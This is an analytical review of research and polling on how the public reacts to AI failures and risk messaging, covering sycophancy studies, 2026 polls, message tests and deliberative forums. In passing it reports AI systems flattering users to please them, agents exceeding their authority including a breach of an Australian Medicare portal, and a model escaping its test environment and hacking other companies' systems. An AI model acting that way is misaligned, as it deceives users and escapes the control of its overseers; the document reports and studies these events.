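Later research has qualified the finding. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with 905 people that the preference for humans over AI shrank when both were improving. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of only 0.21 standard deviations. This aversion varied greatly with the setting and was changing fast.

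MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another recent review, which tries to explain the variation. It found that people favour AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and that the task doesn't need to be tailored to the individual. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants were willing to seek AI advice on their relationships again, although the review's finding implies that people would be wary of using AI for such a personal task. Perhaps they were willing because a chatbot that agrees with someone seems tailored to that person.

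None of this research is about alignment. An inaccurate forecast is usually a sign of limited capability, and people may react differently to a system with the wrong aims. The findings do suggest two ways users might forgive such a system too easily. Users who can adjust a chatbot's personality may keep relying on it because they feel in control. Users who hear that the next version is better may assume that the developer has fixed the cause, when the developer may only have suppressed the most obvious symptom.

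### Outrage and blame

People who recognise a failure also have to decide how bad it is and who is responsible. In studies of sex discrimination in hiring, the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they were less likely to think the algorithm was motivated by prejudice. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible.

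This matters for value failures because many of them happen without anyone meaning harm. Perhaps nobody intended a hiring tool to mark women down, but the women still lose the jobs. People who get angry only when they see a bad motive won't object to such a failure.

Learning about alignment might calm people further by confirming that the software has no ill will toward women, or it might redirect their anger to the company, which chose the training data and could have tested the results. Bigman and colleagues included technology workers among the groups they studied, but a job in technology is a poor measure of how well someone understands alignment.

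Blame can also spread to systems that have done nothing wrong. Manoli and colleagues (2025) found that after one AI system behaved immorally, people thought worse of AI systems in general. In one of their two experiments, this happened with AI but not with humans.

Whether it is unfair to judge other AI systems by one system's failure depends on the cause of the failure. If one company's chatbot leaks medical records because of a botched software update, it would be a mistake to hold this against every other chatbot. But if a chatbot flatters people because raters preferred agreeable answers, other chatbots trained similarly probably do it too. Conceptual knowledge of alignment ought to help people tell these cases apart, but no study covered here has tested whether it does.

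### Users who caught the flattery

We learn little from experiments about what people do at home, weeks later, when a chatbot irritates them. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

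Some users ran their own tests. One, who was building a start-up, proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others asked a rival chatbot the same question, or asked the question twice with a different slant and saw the answer change. These tests are sensible, and none of them requires knowing how models learn.

Users responded in widely different ways. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions to make ChatGPT more critical. Some people learned to skip the compliments, while others switched to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One user had believed in a project because of ChatGPT's praise, and abandoned it after learning that the praise meant nothing. That was not clearly a good decision, since the project may have had merit.

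Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, while 9.5% expressed serious concern. Some of the users who liked it were isolated or recovering from trauma, and said that a chatbot's constant support had helped them. They had noticed the behaviour and did not consider it a failure. It is hard to say that they were wrong without knowing how their lives went afterwards, but people in distress are also poor judges of whether constant agreement is good for them.

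Users' explanations come closer to conceptual knowledge of alignment than anything in the experiments. Many thought that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people using it. Some blamed users for rewarding the flattery. Only about 70 posts and comments, roughly 0.05% of the discussion, attributed it to training on feedback from human raters. Noshin and colleagues did not compare what these users did with what others did, so the study can't show whether understanding the cause led to a better response.

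The percentages are rough because they come from word counts, and a word such as "validation" can appear in many kinds of discussion. People who post about ChatGPT's flattery have also already noticed it, unlike many participants in the experiments described earlier. The study is better evidence of the range of responses than of how common each one is.

### Four kinds of response

A user who recognises a failure can do several things about it, and they protect different people:

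| Response | Example | Who may benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the output | Ignoring a chatbot's praise for a business plan | The user, on that occasion |
| Limiting use | No longer asking AI about relationships | The user, from then on |
| Complaining | Reporting the flattery to the developer | Other users, if the developer acts |
| Blaming the maker | Joining a boycott or demanding regulation | Other users, if the pressure works |

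People who react to an AI's failure in one way do not necessarily react in other ways. In the labelling experiment, for example, people became less inclined to use the chatbot again but did not clearly reject what it had told them.

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a June survey of 2,055 UK adults, in which 42% said they deliberately limit their use of AI. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already do (22%). Neither reason is a reaction to flattery, deceit or any other value failure, although some people may worry about privacy because they don't trust an AI system with their data.

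The people who limit their use do not seem to be the least informed. In *AI*, the report on the survey, Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) found that Generation Z were more likely than older people to use AI regularly and also more likely to limit their use. They were overwhelmingly confident in their ability to use it, but they rated themselves, and the published findings don't cover knowledge of alignment. Limiting use also offers incomplete protection, because 70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. For example, an employer's software can still reject a job applicant who has deleted her chatbot app.

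User complaints have led an AI company to withdraw an update at least once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that praised users so lavishly that many objected publicly. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had relied too much on short-term user feedback. People who had never heard of alignment could tell that something was wrong, probably because the change was sudden and they remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before.

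But the complaints were about an extreme case, and milder sycophancy remained. Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models, including a version of GPT-4o from before the update. They gave the models 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Flattery at this level had caused no comparable outcry. Users have little reason to complain about flattery they enjoy, and a developer that learns from their ratings will receive mostly positive feedback.

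Some people blame an AI's maker, but not always for how the AI behaves. Euronews (2026) reports that support for "QuitGPT", a proposed boycott of ChatGPT, surged after OpenAI signed a February deal on the US military's use of its AI. Supporters objected to a decision by the company's leaders, which they could understand without knowing how models learn. OpenAI may lose customers to a boycott on those grounds, but the boycott gives it no particular reason to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

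## What incidents and messages do to public concern

Most people will never catch an AI agent exceeding its authority, but they can read about one that did. Such news, and campaigners' messages based on it, might make people worry or demand new rules without teaching them why training goes wrong. A lot of this news came out at once in September 2026.

### September 2026

By mid-October, OpenAI had published reports of 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Also in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could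 cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of such dangers.

Pollsters reacted within days. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who called this almost certain. Three days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

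A poll taken after the news can't show the effect of the news unless pollsters asked the same question earlier. YouGov had asked Americans in 2023 whether they worried about AI ending humanity. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who did rose from 42% that year to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings about AI.

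On another question, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, answers to the Quinnipiac University Poll changed little between March and the end of September.

These results are compatible. Someone can become more afraid that AI will end humanity and still find it useful for recipes. The Quinnipiac question concerns daily life, which has little to do with stories about rogue agents and extinction. The baselines also differ. Quinnipiac's was six months old and YouGov's American one was three years old, so most of the rise among liberals may have happened before anyone had heard of Coxon.

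Several measures of worry were rising before September. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll described views of AI as souring, and in the summer Pew Research Center found growing concern among young adults. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%. If a poll found more worry in September than a year earlier, the increase might only reflect this existing trend.

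Filling the gaps by comparing different pollsters can give misleading results. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast. In late September, after the alarming news, the figure in the AP-NORC poll was 64%. Different samples and wording could easily produce a gap of seven points, so the lower figure is not good evidence that the news reassured the public.

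Sampling error alone makes modest changes hard to detect. If two separate polls each interview 1,000 people and about half choose a given answer, chance can make the results differ by about four points. A panel, which interviews the same people again, reduces that margin to about two and a half points if their answers at the two interviews correlate at 0.7. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) describes a panel in which 1,241 of the 1,320 adults interviewed in June and July had also taken part in February and March. The later interviews ended on 19 July, so they could serve as a baseline for September but can't measure its effect.

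A survey question can also understate a rise in concern when most people already say they are concerned. In December 2025, three-quarters of people in Britain told YouGov they were concerned about a threat to humanity. Any later increase in worry might show up mainly as people moving from "somewhat concerned" to "very concerned", which a headline figure combining the two would not show.

### Too many causes at once

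Even a clear rise in public concern in September would not show that the incidents caused it, because industry leaders were issuing warnings in the same weeks and the midterm elections were less than two months away. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports the Politico figures alongside a call by Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, to "pump the brakes" on AI. Meanwhile, President Trump was dismissing fears about existential risk.

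YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. This partisan pattern is what we would expect if many voters took cues from politicians they trust, as voters often do. But liberals and conservatives also follow different news outlets, and liberals had other reasons to distrust companies that were on good terms with the administration. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

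The incidents are also hard to assign to a single date, because most of the agents' misbehaviour took place in the spring, some became public over the summer, and OpenAI kept adding cases into October. A count of published cases also depends on how willing a company is to publish them, so OpenAI could look more dangerous than a rival only because it disclosed more.

A comparison between countries could isolate the effect of one incident. Suppose polls asking the same question before and after news of the Medicare breach had shown concern rising by eight points in Australia and five in New Zealand. People in both countries heard the same warnings from American executives, but only Australians learned that an agent had got into their own health system. If concern would otherwise have risen equally in both countries, the breach would account for about three of Australia's eight points. Nobody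 seems to have collected such figures.

Reading the September polls as a demand for a particular policy is also risky. In the Politico poll, which offered a choice between pausing AI development and carrying on, 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured carrying on. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over carrying on probably want something in between.

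### Earlier episodes

A similar burst of warnings came in May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov (2023) had been asking Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016. After the statement, the share naming AI suddenly rose by ten points. Because people could choose only three causes, this question comes closer to measuring salience than most.

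Internet searches suggest that the 2023 statement had less effect on the public than its publicity implied. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tracks Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the statement but stayed rare, and the British government's AI safety summit that November made little difference. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, when news spread about the death of a Californian teenager whose family sued over his conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", previously close to zero, rose at the same time.

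People who searched for "AI suicide" may only have been looking for the news story, so those searches don't show how many became worried. The rise in searches for regulation is more interesting because it suggests that one family's loss led people to think about rules, which years of warnings about extinction had not done. Search data can't show who these people were or what they did next.

Pew recorded a jump in public concern about AI between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, and it has not reversed. This is the best sign that an episode can have lasting effects, but ChatGPT also spread through workplaces and schools in those months, so the extinction warnings may explain little of the increase.

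### Frightening headlines and present harms

Experiments avoid these problems by deciding at random who receives a message. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used one to test the common objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked people to discuss actual risks instead.

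Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. The first group's headlines warned of catastrophe, the second's described present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's praised AI. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style, so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

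These are the effects of the catastrophe headlines, compared with no headlines:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Clear after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
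| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would appear significant by chance even if headlines had no effect.

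The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, by about 7% of the scale. In February they also made present harms seem more possible, rather than distracting people from them. We would expect this if frightening headlines make people feel worse about AI in general, as the affect heuristic predicts.

Only one result supports the critics. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. A larger experiment in June did not reproduce this, but its result is compatible with a true fall of up to roughly 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, so reading about catastrophe could still distract people slightly from present harms. The experiments also tested only what individuals think. Even if every reader can worry about both, talk of extinction could crowd out other subjects on front pages and in parliaments, where space and time are limited.

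Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so, whatever they read. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the main article does not report the results. Because the headlines did not explain how a system could come to pursue the wrong goal, the experiments show the effect of alarming claims, and explanations may have a different effect.

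### Which messages people pick

People who want the public to act on AI have tried to find out which messages would persuade the public. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and compared them using maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

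On average, messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality and mental health did worse. Extinction ranked last overall and worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six. Wording also mattered. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst.

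The method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 30 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 25. People forced to choose between them would usually pick jobs, so extinction would score poorly even though it persuades nearly as many people. If the true figures were 3 and 2, the ranking could look the same. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to show each person one message, show a control group none, and count the signatures in each group.

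People are also poor at predicting what will move them. In the paper's focus groups, for example, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own work with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that did best in the survey may not be the one that gets people to write to their representatives.

Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They work at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they hope that pressure over jobs and children will lead to safety tests and independent audits that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that this pressure might produce only age limits for chatbots. Their commitment is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, but not to dismiss the ranking, since people alarmed about extinction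 would hardly have wanted that theme to come last.

If their strategy works, it will work largely without explaining alignment. A father who demands audits because he fears for his daughter needs to know that chatbots can harm children, but not how a reward in training can go wrong.

### A real incident in place of a warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to showing what an incident adds to a message. Engagious, a research firm, played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to record their moment-to-moment reactions.

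In the first round, at the end of July, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round in August, more details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a sizable persuasive effect and says that dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

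One can see why an incident might succeed where a warning fails by treating both as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that AI companies can't reliably control their agents. Her odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If she thinks a serious breach is four times as likely when companies lack control, news of one multiplies her odds by four, to 1, which is a probability of 50%. But if she believes executives would talk about doom whether or not they had control, because it makes their products sound powerful, their warnings shouldn't change her estimate.

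The Express Tribune describes a Politico poll in which about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

The dial tests are only suggestive, however. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, and it changed more than the incident between rounds. It dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the second script more convincing. The summary gives no scores or participant numbers, so readers can't judge what "sizable" means.

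The firm was looking for a narrative that supported safety rules, and it found one. It also tested an optimistic script and judged its arguments weak. A more skilful optimist might have written a better script, so a fair comparison would let each side write its own.

Another finding fits the deficit claim less well. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government tests of AI systems and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. National polls fit this pattern. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, well above the share worried about human survival. Campaigners who explain alignment to win support for safety rules may be addressing people who already support them.

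Participants differed in how much they trusted the government with these rules. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk at Harvard in March 2026 that contained more argument than any headline or script. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models might interpret human goals better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions afterward.

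About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered surveys both before and after. The rise in their median estimate of the risk, from 50% to 70%, makes the evening sound more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from one range (40 to 60%) to the next (60 to 80%). The average rose by only about six percentage points. Fifty-four of the 89 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down. The changes differed greatly by how much people said they had known beforehand:

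| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

Newcomers changed most, as the deficit claim would predict. But people rated their prior familiarity only after the event, so those impressed by Soares may have underrated how much they had known beforehand. This could explain part of the pattern.

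The change among experts is based on two people, so it may mean nothing. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage better with the objections. If they are right, a fuller understanding of alignment might sometimes reduce worry, because it includes knowing the reasons for hope.

The people who ran the evening also wrote the study. Soares has argued for years that the danger is grave, and Kestin was the moderator. They list the self-selected audience and possible social pressure among the study's weaknesses. The study also had no control group and didn't test what people had learned, so it can't show why anyone's estimate changed. An audience member could have left more worried because she followed the argument about training, or because a confident speaker told her that everyone might die.

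Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, with average confidence rising from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and by 0.80 among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. They may be right, but feeling clearer is not evidence of understanding. The Estonian students who read a longer text about ChatGPT also felt better informed, but they were no better at spotting its mistakes.

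### Making a distant risk personal

If threats to jobs and children worry people more than extinction does because they feel closer to home, making a remote danger feel close might raise concern about it too. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine* with a program that helps people write a story about their own lives under some future event. It asks about their circumstances, writes an opening, and suggests phrases as they continue. The two events were a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, neither of which concerned misaligned AI.

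In each experiment, a third of the participants wrote such a story for six or seven minutes, a third read an expert's story on the same issue, and a third used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. There were 1,007 participants in the first experiment and 894 in the second. The effects of the personal story, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
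|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policies on the issue | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The program made both risks feel equally close, but it clearly changed what people wanted done about only one of them. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because more people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Political ideology also predicted people's views on science funding better. The researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

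Messages may change opinions less once a subject is familiar and politically divisive. Misaligned AI was an obscure subject a few years ago, as satellite security still is. The news coverage of 2026 and the growing distance between liberals and conservatives may be making it more like science funding, a subject on which a good story affects people's feelings but not their opinions. If so, explaining alignment would have less effect the longer campaigners wait.

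The 14-month wait in the medical story helped some participants picture the problem, but others found it hard to believe, and one person called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Others said that the satellite story described the disruption without explaining how an attack would cause it or how anyone could prevent it. A vivid story about an AI agent could fail in the same way. Readers might remember the ruined holiday or the leaked records without knowing what went wrong inside the system or what rule would help.

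Ashkinaze and colleagues, researchers at the University of Michigan, built the program themselves, so they have an interest in its success, though not in any view of AI risk. They warn that someone could use such a program to make an invented danger feel real, which is a fair worry about any method that works by making things feel close.

### What changed and for how long

The studies measured different outcomes, and an effect on one is weak evidence of an effect on another:

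| Source | Belief or feeling about the risk | Policy support | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Catastrophe seemed more possible | No result in the main article | No result in the main article |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Not measured | Not measured | People picked messages that they thought would move them |
| Engagious | Catastrophe seemed more plausible, and many were horrified | High even among people who did not worry about catastrophe | Not measured |
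| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Average risk estimate rose by 6 points | Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% | Not measured |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Both risks felt closer | Rose clearly for one issue of two | Intentions to vote against cuts rose for satellites |

Few of these results are about worry itself. A person can raise her estimate of a risk from 50% to 70% without becoming more worried. The result closest to action is the intention to vote against a politician who cuts satellite security, but participants reported it on a slider, minutes after writing a frightening story about their own lives.

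None of the studies reports a follow-up with its participants, so none shows that its effect lasted even a week. This is a serious gap because people quickly forget most of what they read, and a campaign needs them to remember until they vote or sign something. The polls are little help because early December was only about ten weeks after the September warnings. Just before the midterms, voters still ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. That gives no sign that events since September had made AI a leading concern, although it might have ranked even lower without them.

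### Whether the explanation did the work

Nobody has yet shown that explaining alignment raises concern. Of these studies, only the one of the Harvard event gave people a substantial argument, and it can't separate the argument's effect from the speaker's. The other studies found changes in concern even though participants received little explanation, which suggests that people don't need one to become more worried.

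In experiments, personal relevance has the best support as a way to make a danger feel close, but those experiments were about satellites and science funding. For AI, the evidence is a ranking of messages that nobody checked against what people later did. The source of a message probably matters too, since the executives whom liberals in the dial tests found fairly convincing did not move conservatives. That comparison was not randomised either, and the two groups may have started with different opinions.

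The reaction to the Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. Participants compared it with *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which suggests that drama played a part. But becoming more worried after learning that an agent has hacked a company is also a sensible response to evidence. Researchers could test the effect of drama by giving some people a gripping account of the incident and others a dry one with the same facts. If both groups became equally worried, the facts would explain the increase better than the drama.

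People can't tell from an incident alone what caused it. Someone who thinks that programmers write a chatbot's rules might be alarmed and demand a repair or a prosecution, while someone who knows that training can produce goals nobody chose has more reason to ask what tests the next model must pass before its release. Engagious did not report asking its participants why they thought the agent acted as it did. If a short explanation changed their answers to that question, it would be worth including in accounts of an incident even if it made nobody more afraid.

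## What taking part in AI decisions and audits changes

Public participation gives people an active role, whereas they only receive warnings, lessons and campaign messages. Suppose a hospital plans to let a chatbot advise patients. The hospital could ask local people to deliberate on policy, such as whether the chatbot may answer questions about chest pain. It could also ask them to set values for the chatbot, such as how blunt it should be with a frightened patient, or to look for failures by trying to get bad advice out of it.

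People may learn about AI from any of these tasks. They may also improve the hospital's policy or the chatbot without getting better at noticing misbehaviour themselves.

### How a deliberation runs

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it. Meta (2026) describes the steps in its Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab:

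1. The organisers choose a topic that involves difficult trade-offs and prepare briefing materials with outside experts.
2. Polling firms help to recruit a sample meant to resemble the population, and everyone answers a survey.
3. Participants study the materials and discuss the topic in groups of eight to ten. Software manages the queue of speakers.
4. Between discussions, participants put questions to a panel of experts.
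5. Everyone answers the survey again. The participants don't have to agree on anything.

A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and longer, and its members write recommendations together. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) describes one that Belgium held on AI in 2024. Sixty people met in Brussels over three weekends. They saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, questioned experts, drafted nine key messages about AI in Europe and voted on each one. EPFL (2025), a Swiss technical university, reports on an assembly whose 40 members drafted 20 proposals on subjects such as labelling human creations and supporting people who change careers.

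### Why the control group matters

Suppose 40% of the participants in a deliberative poll want the law to require outside tests of AI systems, and 52% want this after deliberating. It is tempting to credit the discussion with all 12 points. But in a control group, whose members answered both surveys without deliberating, support rose from 41% to 47%. Perhaps a rogue AI agent was in the news that week, or the first survey made people think about the question. Participants would probably have changed about as much without the event, so the estimated effect is:

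(52 − 40) − (47 − 41) = 6 percentage points

Half of the apparent effect has disappeared, leaving six points. If each group had 400 people and their answers in the two surveys correlated at 0.7, chance alone could produce a difference of about five points, so the remaining effect would be only just convincing.

A control group can also reveal an effect that a before-and-after comparison would hide. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a forum about chatbots that Meta and Stanford held in October 2023. One proposal would let people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person. German participants' average support hardly changed, from 3.16 to 3.04 out of 10, while support in the German control group fell from 3.88 to 3.31. The deliberation seems to have kept support about 0.45 points higher than it would otherwise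 have been, though the control group started higher and had further to fall.

The comparison is fair only if similar people stay in both groups. In that forum, 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots may be more willing to change their minds than people who fill in another survey. Even assigning people to the groups at random would not remove this difference.

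### What changed in the deliberations

The 2023 forum had 1,545 participants in four countries and 1,108 people in the control groups. These are some of the participants' answers before and after:

| Measure | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |
| Knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate | 25% → 33% | 40% → 60% | 29% → 46% | 34% → 50% |
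| Recognised an accurate definition of how chatbots work | 38% → 37% | 44% → 49% | 41% → 47% | 30% → 37% |
| Knew what data language models train on | 23% → 27% | 28% → 41% | 13% → 21% | 20% → 24% |
| Had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT | 62% → 74% | 62% → 69% | 64% → 74% | 60% → 71% |

People mostly came to know more about AI, like it more and use it more. The classic deficit model predicts this, but we would expect the opposite if learning about AI in general made people worry. In *Navigating the Future of AI*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement of the results, associate director Alice Siu says the shift was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI.

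Chang and colleagues don't compare these figures with matching ones for the control groups, so we can't tell how much of the change would have happened anyway. Chatbots were spreading quickly in late 2023, and some of the new users might have tried one that month without an invitation from Meta.

People can evidently grow fonder of AI overall while also coming to accept specific criticisms of it. Among participants in Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. That idea is close to conceptual knowledge of alignment. In Germany, the statement that gained the most support was that chatbots raise privacy concerns by asking for personal information.

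Chang and colleagues compare participants with the control groups on the policy proposals. The most consistent result was a fall in support for chatbots using someone's past conversations without telling them. Relative to the control groups, the fall was 1.15 points out of 10 in Brazil, 0.60 in the United States and 0.49 in Spain. The 0.46-point fall in Germany could be due to chance. Across 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons were statistically significant, when about seven would be expected by chance alone. In the United States, only four of the 36 comparisons were significant, compared with two expected by chance, so the American evidence that deliberation changed opinions is weak.

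A second forum on generative AI, in October 2024, involved nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the centre that houses the lab, people in several countries became much more likely to see benefits in AI. The share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Fewer participants agreed that proactive AI agents are intrusive. Participants understood some facts about AI better, but still found technical ideas such as hallucination difficult.

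A Norwegian study had a similar result with a stronger design. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* describes a deliberative poll, with a control group, on whether officials should use AI when they place refugees, help unemployed people into work or decide on parole. After learning about these uses, participants were more supportive of AI in such decisions overall, even though a biased system could do serious harm in areas like parole and welfare.

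The members of the Belgian panel became less worried as well. In the official report, Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped to run the panel, gives their average agreement with several statements, out of 5:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of artificial intelligence worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Artificial intelligence threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
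| Artificial intelligence has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |

These changes are large, but the report has no control group to compare them with. The panel's members were also not typical, since nearly all of them strongly agreed at the start that AI was useful. The organisers deliberately left out any description of how AI and its components work, so a lesson on its inner workings can't explain why worry fell, although experts did answer members' questions about what AI is.

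By contrast, the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* left with higher estimates of the danger. The main speaker at that event argued that AI might destroy humanity, while the Belgian panel began with demonstrations of what AI can do. Information about AI can apparently raise or lower people's concern, depending on what it covers and who presents it. None of these events tested whether teaching people why training can produce goals that nobody chose changes how concerned they are.

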